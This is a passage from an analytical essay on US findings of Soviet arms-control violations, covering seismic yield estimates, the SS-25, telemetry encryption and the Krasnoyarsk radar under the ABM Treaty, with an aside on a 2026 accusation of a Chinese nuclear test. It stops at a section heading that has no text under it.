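The strongest part of their critique concerned nuclear tests. American analysts could not measure a Soviet explosion on the spot. They estimated its yield from body waves, the seismic waves that travel through the earth's interior, using a formula of this form:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the recorded magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Analysts find the constants a and b from explosions of known yield. The Americans had found theirs in Nevada, where relatively recent volcanic activity has left rock that absorbs body waves. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on older, more stable rock that lets them through. The same bomb registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, so the Nevada formula overestimates its yield.

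A small difference in magnitude greatly changes the estimated yield because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. With b at about 0.75, a typical value, an extra 0.35 in magnitude multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like an illegal one of about 440 kilotons. The first American estimates for the largest Soviet tests were as high as 400 kilotons.

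The US government introduced a correction in 1977 and 1978 and later increased it. The Federation of American Scientists gave the first correction as 20 percent and the later one as 30 percent, but several seismologists thought it should be between 35 and 45 percent. These percentages are probably hundredths of a magnitude unit, which seismologists usually used when discussing the problem.

Using the 30 percent correction, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) counted nine Soviet tests above the limit in about five years, including two between 200 and 250 kilotons and one just above 300. If the right correction was 0.45 of a magnitude unit instead of 0.30, each estimate should be divided by about 1.6. The largest test would then be about 190 kilotons, and the next two between 125 and 160. Much of the accusation therefore depended on which correction an analyst chose from a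 range that experts were still debating.

The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden reduced the problem by relying mainly on surface waves, which travel along the ground and vary less with local geology. They concluded that no Soviet test had exceeded 150 kilotons, although several had come close. Mike Nordyke, who directed the verification programme at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, also saw "no hard evidence" of violations. Even if DARPA's count was right, all but three of the nine could have fallen within the treaty's allowance for one or two slight accidental breaches a year.

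A Defense Department chart seemed more damning. The largest tests in Kazakhstan appeared to double in yield between 1978 and 1979, soon after Washington had changed its formula. Senator Jesse Helms and other critics suspected that the Soviets had learned of the change and exploited it. Sykes and Evernden drew up a fuller chart, which showed yields rising in at least three steps from 1976. The Soviet Union had previously held its large tests on an Arctic island and was now moving them near the city of Semipalatinsk. Sykes and Evernden thought it was probably increasing the yields gradually while it checked how badly the city shook.

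In 1987 Reagan said the finding stood "with our existing knowledge", but he ordered a review of American methods for estimating yields. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. That year each government measured a nuclear test at the other's site, using a cable in the ground close to the explosion. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for such measurements.

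The finding of a "likely violation" was probably wrong, but by hedging it the administration at least warned Congress that it might be. The administration also openly reconsidered its methods, which it did not do for yellow rain.

### The SS-25 and the 5 percent rule

SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-X-24, which carried ten warheads. In February 1983 it tested another missile, which American officials called the SS-X-25, then the SS-25 once it was no longer experimental. The Soviet government said this missile was a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s.

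A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight of everything the missile sends toward its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that aims and releases them. The SS-13 and SS-25 both had three stages and burned solid fuel, so the dispute was about size, especially throw-weight.

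If the SS-13 had a throw-weight of 600 kilograms, a modernised version could have between 570 and 630 kilograms, and a missile with 1,000 kilograms would count as new. But if American analysts had underestimated the old missile and its throw-weight was really 960 kilograms, the new one's would be only about 4 percent greater, which was legal. The United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13, and Soviet officials exploited this by replying that the Americans had miscalculated the old missile's payload.

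Pike and Rich therefore argued that the SS-25 could not count as a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above 5 percent. In arms control, that standard rewards a country for hiding evidence, though it is sensible for a criminal trial. The Soviet Union was encrypting much of the data from these tests.

In the 1991 START treaty, the two sides recorded throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25. START had its own counting rules, but a 67 percent difference is hard to reconcile with the Soviet explanation. "Probable violation" was a fair grade in January 1984, after only four or five test flights. Reagan (1987) dropped the "probable" in that year's public report, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, and he seems to have been right.

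Officials had prepared a second charge in case the first failed. If the SS-25 was only a modernised version of an existing missile, SALT II required its single reentry vehicle, the part containing the warhead, to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The negotiators wanted to prevent either side from building a one-warhead missile with room for more. American officials had usable data from only one test, and in it the reentry vehicle was too light. The Soviets denied breaking the rule and implied that they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the reentry vehicle.

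Pike and Rich pointed out that the missile could hardly have carried another warhead anyway. Earlier reports had put the reentry vehicle at 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight. At 45 percent, two would take up 90 percent and leave 10 percent for the aiming and release equipment, which normally needed about half.

### Encryption

During a test flight, a missile radios performance data to its designers on some 40 to 60 channels. American ships, aircraft and ground stations listened in on these signals, called telemetry. SALT II allowed the Soviets to encrypt telemetry except when this "impedes verification", but the treaty did not list the channels that the other side needed. The CIA had wanted a complete ban. Paul Warnke, an American negotiator, was comfortable with the looser wording because he expected the Standing Consultative Commission to settle any disputes.

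Press estimates of the encrypted share of Soviet telemetry ranged from 30 to 98 percent. The Soviets maintained that none of the encryption impeded verification, and reportedly offered to discuss the matter if the United States would specify the channels it needed. American officials answered that the Soviets already knew which ones. Their caution was understandable, since a list might reveal what the United States could intercept. Pike and Rich reasonably replied that naming channels the Soviets were already blocking would reveal little.

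Even so, they accepted that Washington was "probably justified" in claiming a violation. American listeners could tell when a signal was encrypted, so the basic facts were fairly secure. The SS-25 dispute also supports the finding, because analysts worked out throw-weight partly from telemetry. The finding was weak on the rule itself, because the two governments had never agreed on how much encryption was too much, and no later discovery could settle that question for both of them.

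### The SS-16 and the administration's answer

SALT II banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16. The Soviets kept between 40 and 200 of these missiles in a warehouse at the Plesetsk test centre, along with a few mobile launchers. In 1982 Richard Perle said the claim that they had been deployed "goes beyond the evidence available to us". In reply to a senator's question of March 1983, the Defense Department wrote that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk. Less than a year later the administration called the activity there a probable violation.

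According to Pike and Rich, officials now reasoned that the missiles counted as deployed because crews could quickly move them from the warehouse to the launchers. This argument is weak because the Soviets had not tested the missile since 1975, its third stage had repeatedly failed, and the United States also kept obsolete missiles in storage. In 1987, after three more years of monitoring, the administration still said "probably".

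In the 1987 report, Reagan answered the complaint that the administration was objecting to trivial violations. He argued that the SALT II violations involved the treaty's "core or central provisions" and gave the Soviets additional strategic capability. He added that testing above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons would allow them to develop more powerful weapons than the United States could within it. He also held that violations destroyed the confidence needed for new agreements, whatever their military effect. For that reason he reported that radioactive debris from Soviet underground tests had drifted across the border, in breach of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, while acknowledging that it had "no apparent military significance".

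The administration was right on this point. Congress had asked about compliance, and a violation with no military effect is still a violation. But the argument does not apply to the SS-16 or the test limit, where the critics doubted that any violation had taken place.

### The claimed Chinese test of 22 June 2020

American officials have recently faced a similar problem with an even weaker seismic signal. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno accused China of nuclear testing and dated one test to 22 June 2020. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) quotes him as saying that China had used "decoupling" to hide its activities. Decoupling means setting off a device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock.

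Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described the evidence on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 kilometres away. RFE/RL's *New START* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion". The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he also ruled out an earthquake and said the data did not fit a mining blast.

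The event was tiny compared with ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Each whole step in magnitude means ten times more ground motion, so even the weakest of those tests produced more than 100 times as much as this event.

The Kazakh station belongs to the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which watches for breaches of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the about 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a nuclear test, and it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

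The two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor without being able to identify its cause. But Yeaw described "a singular explosion", which fits poorly with two events. The organisation's coordinates place them about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak signals are probably imprecise.

Independent seismologists took a middle position. Explosions and earthquakes produce different proportions of seismic wave types, because an explosion pushes outward on all sides while an earthquake is a slip along a fault. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear testing, thought the proportions in this case fitted an explosion. But he considered a natural event still possible because the signal was weak and came from a single station, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. If it was a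 nuclear test, he estimated the yield at perhaps tens of tons, or at hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if the Chinese had detonated it in a cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, also left open whether a test had been too small for the network to detect, the data centre had missed it, or nothing had happened.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared commercial satellite images from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no signs of a test in the northern tunnel area. But a small explosion in a deep cavity might not leave any.

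China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had said that the United States would return to testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. This gives outsiders a reason to ask for good evidence, though it does not make the accusation false. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, took the claim seriously because secret intelligence might support it and because China has been expanding the Lop Nur site. He may be right, but the public cannot give much weight to evidence that officials will not confirm exists.

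It was also unclear which kind of duty China was accused of breaching. China has signed but not ratified the 1996 treaty, which is not in force. A test might breach a signatory's legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, or only the political commitment in China's own testing moratorium. DiNanno referred to "test ban commitments", which could mean either. Officials would have had to specify which duty they meant in a compliance report.

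Earlier compliance reports were more cautious. According to the Arms Control Association, the August 2019 edition said that China had probably carried out tests or experiments in 2018 but did not find a violation. CSIS observed that officials listed most of the Chinese testing issues in the 2020 summary as concerns on which they could not reach a determination. The public evidence about 22 June 2020 supports the same grade. Yeaw's "very little possibility" is closer to the "almost certainly" of 1984, and he has not published enough to justify it.

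Better measurements may help. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off an underground chemical explosion to improve detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). An explosion of known size lets analysts check their formulas, and the Americans had no such explosion in Kazakhstan in 1984. But it cannot show how the rock at Lop Nur behaves unless China allows measurements there.

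### The evidence behind the sound findings

The Helsinki finding was probably the easiest of the seven to check. The Final Act required the Soviet Union to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops and give details about them. The Soviet notice for Zapad-81 omitted the exercise's name and the number of troops, so anyone could see the problem by comparing the notice with the Act. The Krasnoyarsk finding was similarly easy to check, because the radar's position was visible from space and the treaty restricted where such radars could be built.

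Where the evidence was less direct, findings held up better when several independent sources agreed. For the biological weapons programme, officials had a suspicious outbreak, activity at specific sites and reports about the research, and an error in one would not have invalidated the others. The SS-25 finding grew stronger as the Soviets flight-tested and then deployed the missile.

The yellow rain finding depended heavily on whether laboratories were right about toxins in a few samples, and the test-yield finding on whether analysts were right about the rock under Kazakhstan. Both measurements were difficult. Outside scientists found the weakness in each finding because they could examine some of the evidence, which they could not do for findings whose evidence stayed in the classified version.

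## The treaty rule on radars and the evidence at Krasnoyarsk

American satellites could show where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced. To prove a violation, the United States also had to establish what the radar was for, because the ABM Treaty allowed a radar of any size at that spot if its purpose was to track satellites.

### The rule and its exemptions

Under Article VI(b) of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full, each country could deploy future "radars for early warning of strategic ballistic missile attack" only "along the periphery of its national territory" and "oriented outward". The article does not specify how close to the border a radar must be.

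A separate rule appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a collection that includes the interpretations both delegation heads initialled on the day of signature. It covers phased-array radars. These have a fixed face made up of many small antennas, and they steer their beam by adjusting the timing of the signals instead of turning a dish. Because the beam can jump between objects almost instantly, one radar can track many warheads at once. The parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a "potential" above three million, defined as:

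potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

The limit of three million watt-square metres came from the smaller of the two large phased-array radars that the treaty allowed at a site defending missile silos. This is low for a warning radar, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was certain to exceed it. Its transmitting antenna measured 30 by 40 metres, an area of 1,200 square metres, and would reach the limit at an average power of 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses.

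The limit did not apply to radars at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, or to early-warning radars that met the conditions of Article VI. It also did not apply to radars for "tracking objects in outer space" or for use as national technical means of verification. The parties did not restrict where these last two kinds could be built or which way they could face, and they set no test for telling a satellite-tracking radar from a warning radar.

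### Why the treaty regulated place and direction

The negotiators wanted to stop either side from building radars that could guide a nationwide missile defence, but a radar that warns of an attack also collects much of the information that a defence needs. In July 1970 the American delegation told the Soviets that their existing warning radars, known in the West as Hen House, had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. As with the disputed Soviet silos of 1973, satellite photographs could not show whether a government intended a radar for warning or for missile defence.

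Placing warning radars at the border, facing outward, made them less useful for defence but no less useful for warning. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar cannot detect objects below its horizon, or behind it if it has a single fixed face. A border radar detects warheads early but loses them once they pass over it toward targets in the interior. An attacker can also reach it first. A radar deep inside the country, facing across its territory, can track warheads until they are much closer to their targets, but it gives later warning.

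In their 1984 review for the Federation of American Scientists, John Pike and Jonathan Rich called the rule a "practical, operational definition" of an early-warning radar. A government that only wanted warning would usually put its radar on the border anyway. The exemption for satellite tracking weakened the rule, because a radar's legality could still depend on its purpose.

### The building

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, identifies the Krasnoyarsk radar as a Daryal-U, a version of the Daryal. Western analysts called the Daryal the Pechora, after the northern town where the Soviet Union built one of the first. The Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979 as part of a planned series.

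A Daryal radar has two buildings 500 metres to 1.5 kilometres apart. One transmits radio waves from a face of 30 by 40 metres, and the other receives the echoes on a face of 80 by 80 metres. The waves are 1.5 to 2 metres long, which is long for a radar. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, a Washington Times article based on the secret version of the 1984 compliance report, wrote that the complex was 479 feet long and 288 feet wide (146 by 88 metres). Newspapers described the radar as 10, 22 and 30 storeys tall. The photographic analysts estimated its height at 86 metres, or about 25 storeys.

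Podvig estimates that the radar faced a bearing of 40 degrees, roughly northeast, toward Alaska. A Daryal radar covers about 110 degrees, so its view would have run from slightly west of north to slightly south of east. Most of the area in front of it was Siberia.

### Checking the distances

Published sources give different distances for the radar's location. Pike and Rich put it about 750 kilometres from Mongolia, the nearest foreign country. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site* reported that the Pentagon used the same figure. Gertz wrote "more than 450 miles", and Time's *A report on arms infractions* gave 500 miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* put the radar about 1,000 miles inside the country.

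Podvig and the two American analysts give almost identical coordinates, near 58.1 degrees north and 92.7 degrees east, so anyone can check these distances by calculating the shortest path over the earth's surface.

| Measured from the radar to | Published distance | Distance calculated from the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolian border | 720 to 800 km in most sources, 1,600 km in one | about 770 km |
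| Arctic Ocean | 1,400 km | about 1,400 km |
| Coast in the direction it faced | 4,000 km | 2,500 to 4,600 km, depending on the exact bearing |
| Bering Sea | over 5,000 km | about 4,000 km |

The figure of 1,000 miles is wrong for the nearest border but close to the distance to the Arctic coast. The Pentagon's figure of 4,000 kilometres to the coast in front of the radar is reasonable but less exact than it sounds, because the distance depends heavily on the radar's bearing. A line on Podvig's estimated bearing runs just inside the Arctic coast for a long way and reaches the sea near the Bering Strait after roughly 4,600 kilometres. If the true bearing was five degrees further north, the line would reach the Arctic coast after only about 2,500 kilometres.

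None of these corrections helps the Soviet case. "Periphery" is vague enough that a lawyer might have defended a radar 750 kilometres from Mongolia if it had faced Mongolia, but the Krasnoyarsk radar faced away from that border, the nearest one, and across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

### The gap in the northeast

The Soviet Union was surrounding itself with Daryal radars, but their coverage had a gap. The radar at Pechora faced almost due north and covered bearings up to about 57 degrees. The new radar at Mishelevka, near Irkutsk, would face southeast, with coverage starting at about 80 degrees. The Krasnoyarsk radar's coverage overlapped both. According to Podvig, the northeast was the only gap in the radar coverage that Russia later inherited.

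An inland radar was a poor way to close this gap. Because the earth curves, an object at distance d along the surface is visible only above a height of

h = R (1 / cos(d/R) − 1)

where R is the earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and d/R is an angle in radians. At 2,000 kilometres, the radar can see anything higher than about 330 kilometres. At 4,000 kilometres, the minimum height is about 1,500 kilometres, and a missile on the most fuel-efficient path never climbs that high. The radar could not have seen such a missile over the Bering Sea at all. It would have had to wait for the missile to come closer.

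Pike and Rich drew the same conclusion from their exaggerated distance to the Bering Sea. They calculated that the radar would never detect submarine-launched missiles aimed at eastern Siberia, and that it would detect those aimed at the Lake Baikal region late and lose track of them well before impact. They suggested that "late warning radar" would be a better name. They would have put it at Tiksi, a port on the Arctic coast, to watch for missiles coming over the North Pole, or at Komsomolsk, in the Soviet Far East, to watch the Pacific, where American Trident submarines patrolled.

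According to Gertz, the secret 1984 American report estimated that a radar on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes of warning than the one at Krasnoyarsk. This is plausible. A long-range warhead travels at about seven kilometres a second, so it covers some 2,500 kilometres in six minutes, and a radar on the Arctic coast could have stood about that much further forward. Six minutes is also a large part of the roughly half an hour a missile from the United States takes to arrive.

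### Was it for tracking satellites?

The Soviet commissioner in Geneva, Viktor Starodubov, told his American counterpart, General Richard Ellis, that the radar had "the specific mission of tracking objects in outer space". He said it would follow crewed Soviet spacecraft from the launch sites at Tyuratam and Plesetsk, and help verify that other countries met their obligations in space. Both stated purposes matched exemptions in the agreed statement.

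Ellis answered that a radar in that position could not observe the launch, entry into orbit or landing of current Soviet crewed spacecraft. Orbital geometry supports this claim, because an orbit's inclination equals the highest latitude the spacecraft passes over. Soviet crews usually flew at an inclination of about 52 degrees, which kept them well south of the radar, and the radar looked north and east. The secret report concluded that the radar would not improve Soviet coverage of spaceflights even at inclinations of up to 70 degrees.

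Some of the public criticism was less careful. The American space scientist Robert Jastrow argued that the radar could not track launches because the Soviet space centre was hundreds of miles east of Krasnoyarsk, but both launch sites are far to the west. Although his conclusion was right, a Soviet official could easily have embarrassed him by pointing out the error.

The Soviet explanation was partly true. Podvig notes that Soviet planners in 1972 wanted all large warning radars to help track satellites as well, and the Krasnoyarsk radar would presumably have done so. But almost any radar that can follow a warhead through space can also follow a satellite. If that were enough to qualify for the exemption, either side could have put a warning radar anywhere, and Article VI(b) would have restricted nothing.

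Pike and Rich proposed a version of the space explanation in which the radar was meant to guide weapons against American satellites passing over Soviet territory. An inland site suits that job, so their theory explained the location better than early warning seemed to. If they were right, the radar's status under the treaty would have been uncertain, since the negotiators had not clearly foreseen such weapons when they exempted space tracking.

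A simpler explanation for the radar's design and direction weakens the theory. The Soviet Union was building the same kind of radar elsewhere for missile warning, and this one faced the gap in the network's coverage. In an internal note, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) described the radar as covering the northeastern missile threat and acknowledged that it contradicted Article VI(b).

### Was it for early warning?

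The radar's likeness to the one at Pechora was the best evidence that it was meant for early warning. Ellis told Starodubov that the new radar had "numerous physical similarities" to radars that the Soviet side had identified as warning radars. This was hard for Moscow to answer without disowning its earlier statements. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) began "Closing the final gap in coverage".

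Gertz wrote that the secret 1984 report ruled out early warning, citing the six lost minutes as evidence. But the same report included Ellis's statement that the radar filled an "obvious and significant gap" in Soviet early-warning coverage. The lost minutes show that the site was inefficient, but they don't show that the radar had some other purpose.

Pike and Rich reasoned similarly when they rejected early warning as the radar's purpose because the site suited it so poorly. They considered whether practical difficulties had determined the location, since Abalakovo was on a branch of the Trans-Siberian railway and large structures are notoriously hard to build on permafrost. They dismissed this explanation because the Soviets had plenty of experience with Arctic construction and ships already supplied Tiksi. That proves the Soviet Union could have built on the coast, but not that it would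 have paid to do so. An American official told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that a legal site would have been possible "at somewhat higher cost". The newspaper's editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

It is less clear how much the Soviet Union needed to close the gap. Podvig considers the gap minor because only the Trident C-4 missiles on American submarines in the Pacific could exploit it, and these were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. But the physicist Michael Lewis, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, pointed out in 1985 that the more accurate Trident D-5 would enter service soon after the radar. About three-quarters of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, and Lewis estimated that an attack that destroyed all of these missiles could leave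 Moscow with as few as 150 to 250 of its roughly 8,000 warheads. A planner who expected the D-5 therefore had more reason to watch the Pacific than Podvig's account suggests.

After the ABM Treaty ended, Russia put a modern early-warning radar into service in the Krasnoyarsk region, as CSIS's *Russia Adds 3 New Radars to Missile Early Warning System* reports. This is weak evidence about Soviet motives in 1979, but it suggests that Russian planners consider the region useful for early warning.

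### Was it for battle management?

Conservatives in Washington thought the radar was for directing interceptors. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (July 1988), Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, passed on a letter from twenty senators, including Bob Dole, John McCain and Jesse Helms. The senators argued that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the 12 radars the United States had planned in 1969 for Safeguard, its own missile defence system. They wrote that it stood near important Soviet missile bases and sacrificed "at least 6 minutes of warning time", and that all this strongly suggested battle management.

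The argument from power is the weakest of these. The senators gave no figures to support the ratio, and a warning radar needs high power to detect small objects thousands of kilometres away. Other things being equal, detection range grows with the fourth root of power, so ten times the power gives about 1.8 times the range. Extra range is at least as useful to a warning radar as to a battle-management radar.

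The Daryal's long wavelength was a serious handicap for battle management, which requires precision. A radar beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. With a wavelength of 1.75 metres and an antenna 80 metres wide, the beam would be about 22 kilometres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. Podvig lists a wavelength of about one centimetre and a receiving antenna 16 metres across for the new battle-management radar near Moscow. Its beam would be only about 600 metres across at the same distance. Operators can locate an object more precisely than the beam's width, but the Moscow radar would still have a large advantage.

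Nuclear explosions also disrupt long radio waves much more than short ones. A blast high in the atmosphere leaves the air full of charged particles, which absorb and bend the waves. A defence against a nuclear attack would have to work among such explosions, some of them from its own interceptors.

Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, acknowledged these problems in a written answer to Senator William Proxmire, calling radars of this kind "vulnerable to direct attack" and potentially susceptible to nuclear blackout (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). He also said that analysts disagreed about how suitable the radars were for battle management, and he questioned whether a defence that depended on a few such radars was worth having.

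The radar could still have helped a defence indirectly. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst for strategic programmes, told senators in 1985 that it could pass tracking data to other radars, which would then guide the interceptors. He added that this capability did not mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide system. His account fits the physics better than newspaper descriptions of the radar as a "battle manager" that would run the defence of Soviet Asia and assess which interceptors had hit.

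But a defence of that kind also needs the other radars and the interceptors. Pike and Rich saw no sign that the Soviets were building these on the necessary scale, and they doubted that anyone planning a breakout would begin with something so conspicuous. Gertz quoted an unnamed American intelligence expert who believed that six large silos across the Soviet Union would hold guidance radars. That would have been important evidence if correct, but one anonymous expert's interpretation is weak support for it.

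Early warning is therefore the best explanation for the radar, though it also had some potential to support a missile defence. By March 1987 the administration had come close to this view. Reagan told Congress that the radar was "primarily designed for ballistic missile detection and tracking", although it might also contribute to battle management.

The United States could call the radar a violation without deciding whether it was for early warning or battle management. Article VI(b) prohibited an early-warning radar at that site, and other articles prohibited an ABM radar there. Only the space-tracking explanation would have made the radar legal. Its purpose still mattered for judging Soviet intentions, because a battle-management radar might be the start of the nationwide defence that the treaty existed to prevent, whereas a misplaced warning radar broke one rule.

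### From "almost certainly" to "violation"

In January 1984, officials had little doubt about the radar's site, so the "almost" in their finding most likely reflected the exemption for space-tracking radars. The Reagan Library text (1984) states this exemption directly before the finding, then gives three grounds for calling the radar illegal: "siting, orientation, and capability". Pike and Rich likewise thought the dispute was essentially "a question of the interpretation of intent".

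In its February 1985 report, the administration dropped the qualification and called the radar a violation, a finding it repeated in December 1985 and March 1987. In 1987 Reagan cited "continuing construction and the absence of credible alternative explanations" as reasons for greater confidence. He also referred to "conclusive evidence" about the radar's purpose, but the public version of the report did not describe that evidence.

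The upgrade was justified because only the Soviet Union knew what the radar was for, and its one explanation did not fit the direction the radar faced. The administration could have made a stronger case for greater certainty by publishing its analysis of satellite orbits, which outside scientists could have checked and which revealed little about American intelligence methods. Much of that analysis reached the public only because someone leaked the secret report to the Washington Times.

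Reagan also wrote that the radar and other activities suggested the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a defence of its national territory. This claim about Soviet intentions was much more speculative than the finding about the radar, so "may" was appropriate, but readers could easily treat both as equally certain.

### The congressional visit of September 1987

In early September 1987, three Democratic members of the House, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spent about four hours at the Krasnoyarsk radar site with four congressional staff members and two scientists. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior Soviet officials had invited them after contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms control group.

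The visitors saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, and brought home samples of concrete. They found shoddy work that Downey said US authorities would have condemned. They saw no walls reinforced against a nuclear blast. They thought the radar was at least two years from completion and unlikely ever to serve as part of a missile defence.

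The Los Angeles Times opinion article *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* described the radar as a "fragile, hollow shell" with no equipment inside to send or receive signals, not even antennas. Corrugated metal covered the front of the receiver and would have blocked any signals, although a French satellite photograph from late 1986 had seemed to show a covering that radar waves could pass through. The visitors' pictures also showed apparently cut cables and used screw holes where connectors were missing. The Soviet hosts said construction was continuing slowly, but the article could not establish whether workers were building the radar or taking it apart.

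The building was not hardened to survive a nuclear attack, which was useful evidence that the radar was not meant for battle management. This was not decisive, because a government can build a vulnerable defence. It also did not help distinguish early warning from satellite tracking, since neither requires a hardened building. The empty rooms were even weaker evidence of the radar's purpose.

The delegation nevertheless announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", reasoning that an unfinished radar was not yet "deployed". The opinion article rejected this, arguing that the treaty explicitly counts facilities under construction. That is not quite right either, because Article II counts components under construction only if they are part of ABM systems. If the radar was for early warning, the relevant provision was Article VI(b), which uses the word "deploy" without defining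 it.

The better reply was the American definition of "deploy", which the article also quoted, as "to site or locate at a particular place". By that definition, the Soviet Union had deployed the radar when it put the building at Krasnoyarsk. This reading also fits the purpose of the rule, because if a radar became illegal only when it was switched on, the other side could not object during years of construction.

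State Department spokesman Charles Redman said that nothing in the visitors' information changed the finding, and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the issue. He called the visit "a small but welcome step" toward openness but warned that the Soviets were seeking publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers the following week. His warning had some merit, since the Soviets had chosen what to show. Still, the visit gave outsiders better evidence about the state of the building than any earlier public source, and some of that evidence was awkward for the Soviets too.

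### Thule, Fylingdales and the American coastal radars

The Soviet Union responded by accusing the United States of violating the treaty with its own radars. The United States had put a new phased-array radar into service at Thule in Greenland and planned another at Fylingdales in northern England. In a November 1987 paper for the Communist Party leadership, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (available from George Washington University), senior Soviet officials summarised their argument that Article VI prohibited such radars outside a country's national territory.

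The United States replied that it was modernising radars that had existed at both places before 1972. Article VI(b) restricted only radars deployed "in the future", so it treated the old sites as exempt and claimed a right to upgrade them.

This was a reasonable argument for keeping the old radars but a weaker one for replacing them, because the new radars were of a different type and much more capable. The treaty article that permits "modernization and replacement" refers to ABM systems and their components, and the United States insisted that these were warning radars. The agreed statement also restricted powerful phased-array radars unless they qualified for an exemption, and neither Greenland nor Yorkshire is on the periphery of American national territory.

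*The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* concluded that the Thule radar was "almost surely a violation". Fylingdales had an extra problem, because the new radar would stand near the old one but not on the same spot. The paper also considered the Krasnoyarsk radar illegal, so its judgement deserves more weight than the Soviet complaint did.

The military comparison favours the United States. Thule and Fylingdales were far forward, on or near the routes of Soviet missiles, and could do little from there to guide interceptors defending the American interior. Pike and Rich cited the American radars in Greenland and Britain as examples of sensible sites for early warning. The United States may have broken the wording of Article VI(b) at Thule, but it did not create the danger that the article was meant to prevent. The Krasnoyarsk radar raised both the legal and the military problem, though its military value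 was limited.

Soviet officials could also question American radars at home, and Time mentioned those in Georgia and Texas. American officials said that all such radars stood at the edge of the country and faced outward. Pike and Rich located them within a few hundred kilometres of the coast or, in one case, the national border, which is a generous reading of "periphery". Each radar also had two faces covering 240 degrees in total, so part of its view crossed American territory. But the radars mainly faced outward, which made this complaint much weaker than the one about Thule.

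In the Standing Consultative Commission, Moscow offered to accept the American radars if Washington accepted Krasnoyarsk. In the summer of 1987 it proposed limiting the radar's electricity supply and allowing periodic inspections, to assure the Americans that it could only track satellites. The proposal implied that the radar could do more without these restrictions. Soviet officials also seem to have offered the congressional visitors a halt to work at Krasnoyarsk in return for a halt at Fylingdales, where construction had not begun.

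*The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* argued that Washington should accept a trade of this kind, because a new radar at Fylingdales was not critical to American defence. The administration refused to exchange a radar it considered legal for one it considered illegal. In instructions published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, it told its delegation to the 1988 treaty review to seek the dismantling of the Krasnoyarsk radar and to "refrain from entering into negotiations" about the outstanding disputes.

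## Why the Soviet Union built the radar and later admitted the violation

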